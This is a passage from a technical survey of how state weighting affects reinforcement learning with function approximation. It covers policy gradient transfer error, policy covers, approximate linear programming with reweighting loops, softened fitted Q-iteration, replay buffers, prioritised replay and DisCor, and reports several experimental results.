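The policy therefore changes as quickly in a state with almost no visits as in any other state with the same advantages. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, starting from uniformly random actions and with a suitable step size, 2/((1−γ)δ) rounds are enough for a per-period regret of δ. That is 2,000 rounds for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, regardless of the number of states or the mismatch. The mirror descent method of Alfano and colleagues also divides the gradient by the visit weights.

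But the result assumes exact advantages in every state. A method that estimates them from its own runs has almost no data from the states it rarely visits, so its estimates there depend on how the approximation generalises. The visit weights therefore still affect the fit, even though they no longer slow down the update.

### Transfer error

To analyse this version of the problem, Agarwal and colleagues separate two kinds of error. They fit action values with a linear function of features, weighting each state-action pair by the current policy's visits. With unlimited data this gives the best fit under those weights. The transfer error is the mean squared error of that same fit in the states that a comparison policy visits, averaged over all k actions. The comparison policy is often the optimal one, but it can be any policy. With unlimited data and many rounds, the best policy found along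 the way satisfies

per-period shortfall from the comparison policy ≤ √(4k × transfer error)

This replaces an older bound, which multiplies the fitting error under the current visits by the worst visit ratio. If the training pairs are drawn from a restart distribution, the older bound limits the transfer error to C/(1−γ) times the fitting error, where C is the largest ratio of the comparison policy's visits to the restart probabilities. Suppose there are two actions, the mean squared fitting error is 0.0001, C is 16.5 and γ is 0.99. The older bound then allows a transfer error of 0.165 and a shortfall of 1.15 per step, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the shortfall can't exceed 1 per step anyway. If the fit is equally accurate in the comparison policy's states, the limit on the shortfall is 0.028 per step.

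The improvement depends on how well the fit generalises. Suppose the current policy visits only B in the two-state example from the first section. The shared values are then 0 for left and 4 for right, and the fitting error is zero. The true values in A are 10 for left and 0 for right, so the transfer error is (10² + 4²)/2 = 58 for a comparison policy that spends all its time in A. The current policy's data alone is not enough to measure this error.

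Agarwal and colleagues argue that modern learning methods often transfer better than worst-case theory suggests. They identify cases where the transfer error is zero, including linear Markov decision processes, whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

Limited data adds a separate error, whose multiplier depends on a coverage factor that measures how well the training data cover the directions in which the features vary. As with the optimal design for fixed weights, knowing the d features is enough to choose restarts that keep this factor at or below d. For the sampling method analysed, this error's term in the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/4), where N is the number of samples per round, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

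Under state aggregation, action values within a group differ by at most the aggregation error ε. A weighted average of them is therefore off by at most ε in any state, so the transfer error is at most ε². Russo points out that this gives a regret of at most 2ε√k for the natural gradient method, where k is the number of actions, with no extra factor for the horizon. With four actions the limit is 4ε, compared with 2ε in Russo's own theorem.

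### Good stationary points can take a long time to reach

Russo's 2ε bound requires only that every group have a positive restart probability, even one in a billion. If a group has any weight, switching to an action that is better on average there has a positive predicted gain, so a policy that could still make such a switch is not a stationary point.

The speed of improvement depends on the size of that gain. At γ = 0.99, a group with a restart probability of one in a billion may have an occupancy of only 10⁻¹¹. If a better action there has an average advantage of 10, the predicted gain from switching to it fully, based on the gradient, is 10⁻¹⁰ per step. Plain gradient steps would hardly change the policy in that group, and noise in sampled gradients would hide the gain. Russo therefore describes a broad starting distribution as critical to the practical success of these methods, although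 the quality of the stationary points doesn't depend on how broad it is.

### When resets are available

A simulator can usually start a run in any state its designer can specify. Russo wrote in 2020 that nearly all applications of policy gradient methods trained policies in simulation. Bhandari and Russo note that many applied papers assume a diverse set of starting states. Some of these papers use explicit restarts, and others expand the range of states during training.

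The method of Agarwal and colleagues also requires resets, because each run must begin with a state and action drawn from the chosen distribution. Even with a simulator, someone has to choose which states to include, and a complicated system may have no list of valid states. Outside a simulator, resets may be difficult or impossible. A robot can return to its usual starting position, but putting it into every position it might later reach is much harder.

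Agarwal and colleagues note that exploration algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX can solve their chain without resets, using a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its size. The vanishing gradient is a problem for methods that search for a policy with a small gradient.

### Building restarts from earlier policies

Earlier policies can also take the agent to states where it can't start directly. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) combines policy gradients with a policy cover, a collection of policies learned so far, and uses their combined state visits as the restart distribution. To draw a state from one policy's discounted occupancy, the agent runs that policy from the usual start and stops with probability 1−γ at each step. The current policy can then take over from that state.

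If a policy in the cover can reach the tenth state of the 20-state chain, the policy that moves right a quarter of the time can start from there and reach the last state in about one run in 72,000, compared with one in 49 million from the start of the chain. Each policy that gets further makes the next part of the chain easier to reach. But past visits can't cover a state that no policy has reached, so the method also has to direct exploration towards new states.

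If the cover contains K equally weighted policies and one of them spends a share p of its time in some state, that state keeps an occupancy of at least (1−γ)p/K in later training. With K = 10, p = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.0002. Unlike purely adaptive weights, these weights don't disappear when the current policy stops visiting the state, and they don't require knowing in advance which states the optimal policy visits.

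PC-PG's sample count and computing time are guaranteed to grow only polynomially, both for problems with a separate value for every state and for linear Markov decision processes. Its guarantee for state aggregation depends on an average error instead of the largest difference within any group. Russo notes that the two measures seem to coincide on his first chain, but that the average can be much smaller in other problems.

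The main drawback is the amount of data required. Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021) describe PC-PG as robust, but cite it as an example of how slowly policy optimisation methods can learn. Such methods can't reuse old samples because they need data from the current policy, and they need many rounds of new samples because each update is small.

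## Can weights that match the resulting policy be computed reliably?

Van Roy's guarantee applies to a solution with matched weights, but that solution still has to be computed. The obvious method is to fit values under some weights, use the resulting policy's state visits as the next weights, and repeat until nothing changes. With greedy policies, this may never converge. Two recent methods use smoothed policies and provably converge, but one proof requires heavy smoothing and the other requires a function class that contains the target values.

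### Why the greedy loop jumps

Let F(w) be the state visit distribution of the policy that results from the weights w. The weights are self-consistent if F(w) = w. With finitely many greedy policies, F(w) takes only finitely many values and jumps between them as w changes. If none of these values v satisfies F(v) = v, no self-consistent weights exist, and repeatedly replacing w with F(w) must eventually cycle. This loop can also cycle when self-consistent weights do exist.

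*Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) gives an example with four states, numbered 0 to 3, and the actions left and right. The policy that always goes right spends 89% of its time in state 3 and 0.1% in state 0. Fitting with these weights wrongly gives state 0 a higher value than state 1, and the greedy policy then always goes left. By symmetry, the next update goes back to always going right. Neither policy is optimal. Starting from the same policy, uniform weights lead to the optimal policy in two updates.

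### A continuous policy guarantees a solution

De Farias and Van Roy (2000), in *Approximate value iteration with randomized policies*, showed that approximate value iteration with current-policy weights need not have a fixed point, but always has at least one for a suitable class of randomised policies. *Truncated Emphatic Temporal Difference Methods for Prediction and Control* (2021) identifies continuity as the condition for a fixed point. A softmax policy, for example, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Like De Farias and Van Roy's randomised policies, it changes continuously with the values, so a fixed-point theorem such as Brouwer's can apply.

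The theorem doesn't show how to reach the fixed point. De Farias and Van Roy also linked fixed points to temporal-difference learning with exploration, whose average behaviour follows a differential equation. Each fixed point is a stationary point of that equation, but the parameters may move away from it even if they start nearby.

Young and Sutton's examples make the gap between existence and convergence concrete. Let ρ again be the share of episodes that go right, and fit to complete returns. In the endless-switching example, the fitted value of right exceeds that of left by 1 − 2ρ, so a softmax policy next goes right with probability

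1 / (1 + exp(−(1−2ρ)/τ))

The solution is ρ = 1/2 at every temperature. Near it, each round multiplies ρ − 1/2 by −1/(2τ), so the distance from 1/2 halves each round at τ = 1 and doubles at τ = 0.25. In the second case, the policy ends up alternating between going right 98% and 2% of the time. Moving the weights only halfway towards the new visits makes the loop converge at τ = 0.25 too, but to the same poor mixture that the actor-critic method with complete returns settled on.

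The solution need not be unique either. In the example with two resting points, right leads by 4ρ − 1. At τ = 0.25, the loop has three solutions, with ρ at about 0.03, about 0.13 and almost exactly 1. Their returns per episode are 0.06, 0.27 and 2. The loop moves away from the middle solution, even with partial steps, because each round pushes the weights further in the same direction. The starting weights determine which of the other two it reaches.

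### Approximate linear programming

Approximate linear programming avoids one of these difficulties, because its fit doesn't depend on a current policy. This passage keeps the costs used in that literature. Let g(s, a) be the cost of action a in state s, and let J∗(s) be the lowest expected discounted cost from s (an earlier section used J for value per step). The approximation Ĵ is a linear combination of features that solves

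maximise Σ_s w(s) Ĵ(s)

subject to Ĵ(s) ≤ g(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Ĵ(s′) for every state s and action a

The constraints keep Ĵ at or below J∗ in every state, so maximising the weighted sum of Ĵ minimises the weighted sum of the errors J∗ − Ĵ. The literature calls w the state-relevance weights. If Ĵ could take any value in each state, the solution would be J∗ for any positive weights. With limited features, the weights determine how accuracy in some states is traded for accuracy in others.

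For example, take queue lengths 0, 1 and 2 with true costs of 0, 1 and 4, and suppose each run ends after one step. The constraints then only require Ĵ to be at or below these costs. If Ĵ is a straight line, it can match the costs at lengths 0 and 1 and be 2 too low at length 2, or match them at lengths 1 and 2 and be 2 too low at length 0. The solution is the first line if length 0 has more weight than length 2, and the second if it has less. A tiny change in the weights can therefore switch the solution from one line to the other.

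State aggregation is an exception. De Farias and Weber prove in *Choosing the Cost Vector of the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* that if each feature is nonnegative and covers its own group of states, every positive weighting gives the same solution, because a single feasible function is the highest in all groups at once. The weights that caused trouble in Russo's chains would have no effect here. However, per-period regret is guaranteed only to be at most 2/(1−γ) times the best approximation error, or 200 times at γ = 0.99, while Van Roy's matched weights give a multiplier of less than 2.

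### Two bounds with different weights

De Farias and Van Roy, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Linear Programming*, suggested giving more weight to states that the system visits often, and left open whether the weights could be chosen adaptively. The formal case for matching comes from two bounds by de Farias and Van Roy (2003), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*. Let E be the smallest possible value of the largest error, and let u be the greedy policy for Ĵ. In their simplest form, which requires that the class include constants, the bounds are

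Σ_s w(s) [J∗(s) − Ĵ(s)] ≤ 2E/(1−γ)

extra cost per step under u ≤ Σ_s η_u(s) [J∗(s) − Ĵ(s)]

The first bound limits the average error under w. The second limits the policy's loss in terms of the same error averaged under the policy's own discounted occupancy, η_u. If w equals η_u, combining the bounds limits the loss per step to 2E/(1−γ). Otherwise, the bounds average the error under different weights and can't be combined this way.

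The combined bound still grows with the horizon, unlike Van Roy's bound for aggregation. Van Roy left open whether the extra factor could be removed. A more general version replaces 1/(1−γ) with a smaller factor when the system tends to return to a few states, and gives less weight to errors in states far from these. De Farias and Van Roy show that, for a stable line of queues, this version of the first bound doesn't get worse as the number of queues grows.

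### The greedy reweighting loop

Le Tallec and Weber proposed the direct approach in an unpublished 2004 manuscript. Their method repeatedly solves the program, simulates the greedy policy and uses that policy's discounted occupancy as the next weights. As in the example with three queue lengths, the program's solution is almost always one of finitely many corners of the feasible region, so the loop may have no fixed point.

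To guarantee that self-consistent weights exist, de Farias and Weber average the program's solution over small random changes to the weights and replace the greedy policy with a softmax policy. Brouwer's theorem then gives such weights for any positive amount of this smoothing, and the combined bound holds up to terms that shrink to zero as the smoothing does. De Farias and Weber also prove that some weights and some optimal solution of the program satisfy the bound without smoothing, but that solution may lie between corners of the feasible region, in which case an ordinary solver wouldn't return it.

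In a 2008 test on a network of eight queues, the loop ran without smoothing and moved the weights 80% of the way to the new visit frequencies in each round. The changes between rounds became small, although nothing guaranteed this. The resulting policies left an average of fewer than 150 customers in the system, compared with 153 to 168 under three simple scheduling rules. Searching over the parameters of a fixed weighting did better, with an average of 134.

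### Weights from the dual program

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable per constraint of the first. Li and colleagues use this dual to update the weights. Its variables λ(s, a) ≥ 0 minimise Σ g(s, a) λ(s, a), subject to

Σ_s Σ_a λ(s, a) [φ_k(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) φ_k(s′)] = Σ_s w(s) φ_k(s) for every feature φ_k

If the features could represent every function of the state, λ(s, a) would be the expected discounted number of times that an optimal policy takes action a in state s, in runs that start from w. With fewer features, the visits balance only in the totals that the features measure, so λ is a rough guide to visits. It is positive only for greedy actions. Each round has four steps:

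1. Solve the dual program for the current weights. If there are several solutions, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Turn λ into a smoothed policy π.
3. Compute the discounted occupancy η_π from the usual starting distribution.
4. Replace w with (1−α)w + αη_π, where α is a step size between 0 and 1.

Write m(s) for the sum of λ(s, a) over actions. The smoothed policy is

π(a | s) = m(s)/(m(s)+h) × exp(λ(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(λ(s, b)/τ) + h/(m(s)+h) × q(a | s)

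Here q is a target policy chosen in advance, such as choosing actions at random, and the constant h > 0 sets q's influence. In states where λ is zero, the smoothed policy follows q. The smoothed policy is used only to choose the weights, and once they settle, the user runs the greedy policy for the resulting Ĵ.

### When the dual-based loop converges

The convergence proof multiplies three sensitivities. Let L be the largest factor by which a change in the weights can change λ, measuring both changes by the sum of their absolute values. Li and colleagues prove that L is finite. A change in λ then changes the action probabilities by at most 1/(2τ) + 2/h times as much, and a change in action probabilities changes the occupancy by at most γ/(1−γ) times as much. The loop therefore contracts if

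γL/(1−γ) × (1/(2τ) + 2/h) < 1

In that case, exactly one weighting is self-consistent, and the loop converges to it from any starting weights. Partial steps aren't necessary, and they only slow the convergence that the bound guarantees.

The condition can require a nearly random policy. For example, if γ is 0.99, L is 1, each state has two actions and q is uniform, the smoothed policy can't choose any action with a probability above about 55% under any τ and h that satisfy the condition, even in a state where λ strongly favours one action. The loop may converge with much less smoothing, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Li and colleagues don't report τ, h or L for their experiments, so it is unclear whether the condition held.

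They also bound the loss of the final greedy policy u. Let δ(s) be the slack in the program's constraint for u's action in state s, which is zero if that constraint holds with equality, and let δ_max be its largest value. Then

extra cost per step ≤ Σ_s w(s) δ(s) + δ_max [R + 2γD/(1−γ)]

The first term is the slack under the chosen weights, which reflects how well the features fit. R is the total mismatch between the weights and the smoothed policy's visits, which is zero once the weights are self-consistent. D is the share of discounted time in which the smoothed policy acts differently from the greedy policy. Someone who knows or can simulate the system can calculate all three without knowing J∗.

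The term with D accounts for the difference between the two policies' visits. That difference is at most 2, but at γ = 0.99 the term is 198D, so it is informative only if the policies disagree less than about 1% of the time. A policy that chooses no action more than 55% of the time disagrees at least 45% of the time. Smoothing the policy enough to guarantee convergence can therefore make the loss bound useless.

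### Queueing and scheduling tests

The first test is a single queue with 50,000 possible lengths and four polynomial features. When runs start with a short queue, fixed weights concentrated on short queues give a policy within 1% of the optimal cost, while weights spread over much longer queues give one that is 32% above it. When runs start with an empty queue, the spread-out weights give a policy with almost twice the optimal cost. The greedy and dual-based loops both settle within ten rounds, and their policies stay within 1.5% of the optimal cost for all three starting distributions.

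The larger tests use eight queues and a clinic that books patients for scans. The table gives discounted costs, so lower is better. The usual fixed weights are geometric for the queues and equal to the starting distribution for the clinic. The dual-based loop uses a random target policy.

| Problem | Usual fixed weights | Visits of a random policy | Greedy loop | Dual-based loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
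| Eight queues | 13,906 | 13,380 | 13,458 | 13,334 |
| Clinic, 10 scans a day | 6,011 | 5,960 | 135,644 | 5,981 |
| Clinic, 60 scans a day | 568,113 | 10,761 | 10,749 | 10,788 |

In the smaller clinic, the greedy loop cycled between two poor policies, and its cost was more than 22 times that of the other methods. It also oscillated on the eight queues, while the dual-based loop moved steadily towards a fixed point. The dual-based loop took about 3,700 seconds on the queues, compared with 13,800 for the greedy loop. Using the fixed-weight policy as the target instead of random actions lowered the cost on the queues to 13,196, but took as long as the greedy loop.

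Weighting states by a random policy's visits, which is also a fixed weighting, did about as well as the dual-based loop with random targets in all three problems, with differences within the margin of error. These results are good evidence against the greedy loop and some common fixed weights, but they don't show that the weights have to match the final policy.

Matching the weights to the policy helped more when there were more features. In a tiny clinic with 252 states and five features, weighting states by the random policy's visits and using the dual-based loop both gave a cost of 29,001. With 70 features, the costs were 16,547 and 15,056, so matching lowered the cost by 9%. Adding the features had already lowered it by 43% under the random policy's weights. Li and colleagues explain that with few features, different weights often give the program the same solution. The weights would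 also stop mattering with enough features to represent J∗ exactly.

### Softened fitted Q-iteration

Van der Laan and Kallus use smoothing in a different way. Their method, occupancy-reweighted soft fitted Q-iteration, learns action values from stored data, so this passage returns to rewards. It replaces the maximum over actions in the fitting target with a soft maximum:

V_τ(s) = τ log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

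Here π_ref is a fixed reference policy that gives every action some probability. The corresponding soft policy chooses action a with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ). As the temperature τ approaches zero, V_τ approaches the ordinary maximum and the policy becomes greedy. At higher temperatures, the policy stays closer to π_ref.

The soft maximum is useful because it changes smoothly with Q. If the action values change by a small amount H(s, a), V_τ(s) changes by the average of H(s, a) under the soft policy, plus a remainder of at most the largest H² divided by 2τ. Close to the solution, this remainder is negligible, and the update is almost the same as evaluating the soft-optimal policy. As an earlier section showed, discounted-occupancy weights make that evaluation contract by a factor of √γ.

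The soft-optimal policy isn't known in advance, so the method uses the soft policy of its current estimate:

1. Estimate the occupancy ratios as in the method for a single policy, but for the current soft policy. Restarts again use states from the data, but the first action comes from π_ref.
2. Hold these ratios fixed as weights for several rounds of regression, recomputing the targets each time.
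3. Lower the temperature and start again from the latest estimate.

Holding the weights fixed works if the estimate is already close to the solution, because the two policies then visit states with similar frequency. In the proof, if no action value is off by more than d, the contraction factor is √(γ exp(4d/τ)), which is below 1 only if d is less than τ log(1/γ)/4. At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, every action value must be within 0.00025 of its target, although values can be as high as 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

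### Lowering the temperature

The third step is meant to get that close. At a high enough temperature, the soft policy hardly depends on Q, so the update contracts from any starting point in the function class. The method then lowers the temperature, which moves the solution gradually. With two actions and a uniform reference policy, the soft-optimal action values change by at most 69 times the change in temperature at γ = 0.99. If each reduction in temperature is small enough, the last estimate at one temperature is close enough to the solution at the next, and the method converges from any start to the solution at any chosen positive temperature.

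The theorem explains why gradual cooling can work, but the steps in its proof are too small to provide a practical schedule. At γ = 0.99, the two limits together allow each stage to lower the temperature by only about 0.004%, so cooling by a factor of ten would take more than 60,000 stages. The experiments used four temperatures.

For exact convergence, the method needs several conditions:

- **The target is representable.** The function class must contain the soft-optimal action values at the final temperature. These values then equal their own fitting targets, so projection leaves them unchanged under any weights. The weights only affect whether the iteration reaches them.
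- **The data cover it.** Every state-action pair in the occupancies must appear in the data. Because restarts use π_ref, the data must include all actions in the states they contain.
- **The class is regular.** It must be convex, and a small average error must imply a small largest error. Linear classes with bounded parameters satisfy this if the features vary enough under the reference distribution.

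To obtain a policy without softening, van der Laan and Kallus stop lowering the temperature while it is still positive, then continue with ordinary fitted Q-iteration, re-estimating the weights after every update. The function class must then also contain the ordinary optimal action values, and the best action's value must be clearly separated from the others except in states where the optimal policy spends little time. Where the separation is small, a tiny error can change the greedy action.

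### Tests of softening and reweighting

Van der Laan and Kallus built two small random problems to isolate the effects of weighting and cooling, both with γ = 0.95 and a final temperature of 0.03. In the first, which has six states, the iteration converged with occupancy weights, but with data weights it cycled between two estimates even when it started within a ten-millionth of the solution. In the second, which has ten states, the occupancy-weighted iteration failed to converge from 190 of 4,096 starting points when it began at the final temperature. It converged from all of them when the temperature was lowered through four values, from 0.8 to 0.03.

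They then estimated everything from 20,000 transitions, repeated this with 300 datasets per problem, and counted a run as successful if its normalised error was at most 0.05. On the six-state problem, the unweighted method never succeeded and the weighted one always did. On the ten-state problem, cooling raised the success rate with estimated ratios from 6% to 100%. But the unweighted method always succeeded there without cooling, so cooling fixed a problem that the estimated weights had caused.

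A larger test used a pole-balancing task with continuous states and 30 datasets of 25,000 transitions. To limit extreme weights, the method raised the estimated ratios to the power 0.2. With cooling, reweighting increased the average discounted return by 5.0, out of a maximum possible return of 150, and it helped in 29 of the 30 datasets. Without cooling, and with ratios estimated only once, reweighting lowered the return by 1.9.

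On 100 further datasets, the gain depended strongly on the power:

| Power applied to the estimated ratios | Change in return compared with no weighting |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.4 |
| 0.2 | +5.1 |
| 0.5 | +6.9 |
| 1 | −16.2 |

In theory the power should be 1, but that value gave the worst result. After further training with that power, a few weights were so large that a typical dataset was only as precise as an equally weighted one with 1.4% as many transitions. Partial matching improved the result in this test, but full matching with estimated ratios made it considerably worse.

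### What smoothing costs in the two methods

In the dual-based method, smoothing affects only the choice of weights, and the final policy is still greedy with respect to the program's solution. The weights therefore match the visits of a more random policy than the final one. Lowering the temperature to remove this mismatch risks bringing back the jumps that made the greedy loop cycle.

Softened fitted Q-iteration instead solves a slightly different problem. With k actions, a uniform reference policy and temperature τ, the soft-optimal action values differ from the ordinary ones by at most γτ log(k)/(1−γ). On Rawat's machine at γ = 0.9, errors below 0.115 can't change the best action in the worn state, so any temperature below about 0.018 preserves that action. The temperature needed to guarantee this falls as the horizon grows, but the method can lower the temperature as far as necessary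 if it does so slowly enough, and the final unsoftened phase can remove the difference altogether.

In exchange, the softened method relies more on the function class than the dual-based loop does. With enough smoothing, the dual-based loop converges for any features that include a constant, though the resulting policy may be poor. For the softened method, if the closest function in the class is off by ε at the final temperature, the proof bounds the remaining error at about 800ε when γ = 0.99. The proof guarantees convergence only if the errors along the way stay within the small region where the update contracts.

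## What weighting does a replay buffer impose, and does changing it help?

Many deep reinforcement learning methods train on random samples of the transitions in a replay buffer, which weights states implicitly. A state's weight is its average share of visits under the policies whose data remain in the buffer, so the weighting lags behind the current policy by an amount that depends on the buffer's size.

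### How the buffer's size sets the lag

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual DQN setup for Atari games. The buffer keeps the last million transitions. After every four new transitions, DQN trains on 32 drawn uniformly from the buffer, so it uses each transition about eight times. The average sampled transition is 500,000 steps old, and a new transition is first used after about 125,000 steps.

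Suppose the policy changes and now spends half its time in a state that earlier policies never visited. If the buffer is full, the weight of that state grows as follows:

| Steps since the change | Buffer of 10,000 | Buffer of 100,000 | Buffer of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

After 10,000 steps with the largest buffer, the new policy visits the state 100 times as often as the fit counts it.

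The lag can also help, because a state keeps some weight after the policy stops visiting it. On Russo's second chain, this would break the cycle. The policy that stays at a position supplies most of the data there, so when the buffer holds equal amounts of data from the two alternating policies, the original state has only about 50% of its group's weight. That is too little for the update to switch to Stay, so the next policy moves everywhere. But once the buffer holds only that policy's data, the original states again have nearly all the weight, and the update switches to Stay at position 2.

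### Approximation, targets and coverage

Changing the contents of a buffer can affect three kinds of error. Approximation error arises when the function class can't fit every state, so the weights determine which states it fits well. Target error arises when a bootstrapped target includes a wrong value for the next state. Poor coverage means the buffer has little or no data for some states or actions.

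A four-state problem from Santos and colleagues separates the first two. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 100 and usually ends the run, but leads to the second state 1% of the time. Action 2 gives a reward of −10 and always leads to the second state. In the second state, action 1 gives −35, action 2 gives 30, and both end the run. The best choices are action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second.

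The fit can represent every value separately, except that it must make action 1 in the second state worth 1.25 times action 1 in the first. The result depends on how the weight is divided between these two state-action pairs.

| Weight on the first state's pair | Targets | First state, actions 1 and 2 | Second state, actions 1 and 2 | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | exact or bootstrapped | 22.1 and 20 | 27.6 and 30 | both |
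| 70% | exact | 48.8 and 20 | 61.1 and 30 | first state only |
| 70% | bootstrapped | 49.0 and 51.3 | 61.3 and 30 | neither |

The mistake in the second row is entirely approximation error, because the targets are the true optimal values. In the third row, the inflated value in the second state enters the target for action 2 in the first state. The value of action 2 there has its own parameter, so the fit reproduces the wrong target exactly. Both choices are correct only if the first pair has between about 48% and 52% of the weight.

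Santos and colleagues also let the agent collect its own data, with a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.25 and random actions 5% of the time. At first the agent mostly took action 1 in the first state. This increased the weight on that state-action pair, which raised the estimated value of action 1 in the second state. The target for action 2 in the first state rose too, until action 2 had the higher estimated value there. The agent then visited the second state more often, which lowered the values again, and the cycle repeated.

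Larger buffers made these swings smaller. With an unlimited buffer the swings died out, but the agent settled on a bad solution in which it couldn't tell the two actions in the first state apart and chose the wrong action in the second. With uniform weights, it chose correctly in both states.

### Earlier comparisons of data distributions

In 2019, Fu and colleagues compared weightings on eight small problems, including grid mazes, a pendulum and a random graph. In one set of tests, they fitted values for every state and action to exact one-step targets. The highest returns came from uniform weights, weights matching the average visits of all past policies, and weights proportional to the Bellman error. Returns generally rose with the weighting's entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. Performance hardly correlated with how much the weights changed between rounds.

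The ranking changed when the method learned from samples in a buffer. The table shows average returns as a share of the optimal policy's return, for networks with two layers of 16 or 64 units.

| Weighting | 16 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer without reweighting | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Uniform over states and actions | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Current policy's visits | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Optimal policy's visits | 0.30 | 0.21 |
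| Prioritised replay | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Uniform weights went from among the best to among the worst. This may be because uniform weighting of a limited sample relies heavily on a few examples of rare pairs, but the tests don't isolate the cause.

Fu and colleagues also found that training on the buffer gave a lower error in the current policy's states than training on fresh data from that policy. The buffer provided more samples, and the resulting drop in overfitting lowered the error by more than the mismatch between the buffer's states and the policy's raised it. They concluded that buffers help mainly by reducing overfitting and covering a broad range of states.

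Santos and colleagues later tested stored datasets on six tasks, including grid mazes, CartPole and mountain car, with networks large enough to represent the optimal values. They trained DQN and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data. Datasets with higher entropy tended to give better policies with both methods.

DQN often failed on data from a nearly optimal policy, but improved substantially when the experimenters ensured that every state-action pair appeared at least once. CQL performed well without this change. Complete coverage wasn't always necessary for DQN either. On mountain car, it reached 97% of the best reward with data covering 68% of the pairs, and 94% with uniform data covering all of them.

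Including every state-action pair in the data wasn't enough either, because performance still fell as the data moved further from the distribution of pairs the optimal policy visits. A pair can be in the data and still have very little weight. For example, a pair that appears once in a 50,000-transition grid dataset has a weight of 0.002%, so the method samples it only about 200 times in ten million.

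### Prioritised replay

Prioritised replay, the method of Schaul and colleagues, samples transitions with large errors more often. Let δ_i be the temporal-difference error of transition i, the gap between its one-step target and the current estimate. The sampling probability is

P(i) = |δ_i|^α / Σ_j |δ_j|^α

apart from a small constant that keeps every probability above zero. The method then multiplies each update by (1/(N P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions. At β = 0 there is no correction, and at β = 1 it cancels the uneven sampling completely. In the Atari tests of this version, α was 0.6 and β rose from 0.4 to 1 during training.

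Sampling and correction together weight a transition in proportion to |δ|^(α(1−β)). At the start of training, this exponent is 0.36, and a transition with 100 times the error of another appears 16 times as often but counts 5.2 times as much in the fit. On average, the updates point in the same direction as those from uniform sampling with a loss of |δ|^2.36 instead of the squared error. The higher power puts more weight on the largest errors, the ones that the classical bounds limit. By the end of training, the buffer's ordinary weights apply again, and prioritising affects only the speed and noise of the updates.

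*Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) points out that prioritising by error also shifts the distribution of next states, and so the targets. Suppose an action always ends the run, with a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its value is 1. The rare reward produces the larger error, so it gets too much weight. With the starting values of α and β, the estimate settles at about 1.7. This bias is separate from how the weight is divided among states, and it vanishes at β = 1.

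In 2015, prioritised replay improved DQN's results on 41 of 49 Atari games. On CartPole, however, *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) reports that prioritised replay needed somewhat fewer episodes than uniform sampling but was no more accurate, and took about two minutes to run instead of 20 seconds.

### DisCor: less weight on unreliable targets

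If a transition's error is large because its target is wrong, giving it more weight only fits the value more closely to the wrong target. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) illustrates this with a seven-state tree where each run goes from the root to one of four end states. The targets higher up depend on the values of the end states, which improve slowly because each run visits only one end state. Meanwhile, the method keeps fitting the root to wrong targets, and shared features spread the errors to other states.

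In a family of tree-structured problems with depth H and 2^H states, training on the states that current or past policies visit provably takes a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to γ^(−H), even if the features can represent the optimal values almost exactly. At γ = 0.9, this factor is about 8 for H = 20 and 38,000 for H = 100. At γ = 0.99, it is only 1.2 and 2.7 for the same depths, so the bound matters mainly when the tree is much deeper than the effective horizon.

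DisCor, short for distribution correction, looks for weights that bring the next fit as close as possible to the optimal action values Q∗, on average over the policy's visits. In the derived solution, a pair's weight is proportional to

exp(−|Q̂ − Q∗|) × |Q̂ − target|

where Q̂ is the new fit. Such weights favour pairs with a large remaining error, but only if their fitted values end up near the optimal ones. Nobody knows these quantities before the fit, so the practical method replaces the first factor with an estimate and drops the second:

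1. A second network, Δ(s, a), estimates how far the fitted value of each pair is from optimal.
2. Its training target is |Q̂(s, a) − target| + γΔ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that looks best in the next state s′.
3. The transition's weight in the main fit is proportional to exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights differ.

With τ = 5 and γ = 0.99, a transition whose next value is probably off by 10 counts 14% as much as one with a reliable target. The derivation is less rigorous than the formula suggests, because it assumes that each action value can be adjusted separately. In that case, an exact fit would leave no error for the weights to affect.

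DisCor's measured gains were largest on difficult tasks. Kumar and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for continuous control. On a benchmark of ten robot tasks learned together, SAC with DisCor had 1.5 times the success rate of SAC alone, and after 500,000 steps it was making progress on seven tasks, compared with three for SAC alone. On six separate manipulation tasks, it learned faster or reached a higher success rate in most cases, while prioritised replay did poorly. The benefit was small on the standard simulated robots, which SAC already handled well.

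### Estimated current-policy weights

DisCor is designed to reduce target error, whereas Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights*, try to remove the buffer's lag. They minimise the squared temporal-difference error weighted by the current policy's visits, since errors in frequently visited states should harm the policy update most. They also prove that the stationary distribution is the only weighting under which policy evaluation always shrinks the weighted distance between two value functions by a factor of γ. Other weightings, such as discounted occupancy, can still guarantee convergence, but at a slower rate.

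The method needs the ratio between the current policy's visits and the buffer's, but it doesn't need the probabilities with which old policies chose their actions:

1. Keep a large buffer of a million transitions and a small one with the latest 10,000.
2. Train a network to distinguish pairs in the small buffer from pairs in the large one. Its output estimates how much more common each pair is in the small buffer.
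3. Raise this ratio to the power 0.2 and divide by the average, so that the weights average one.
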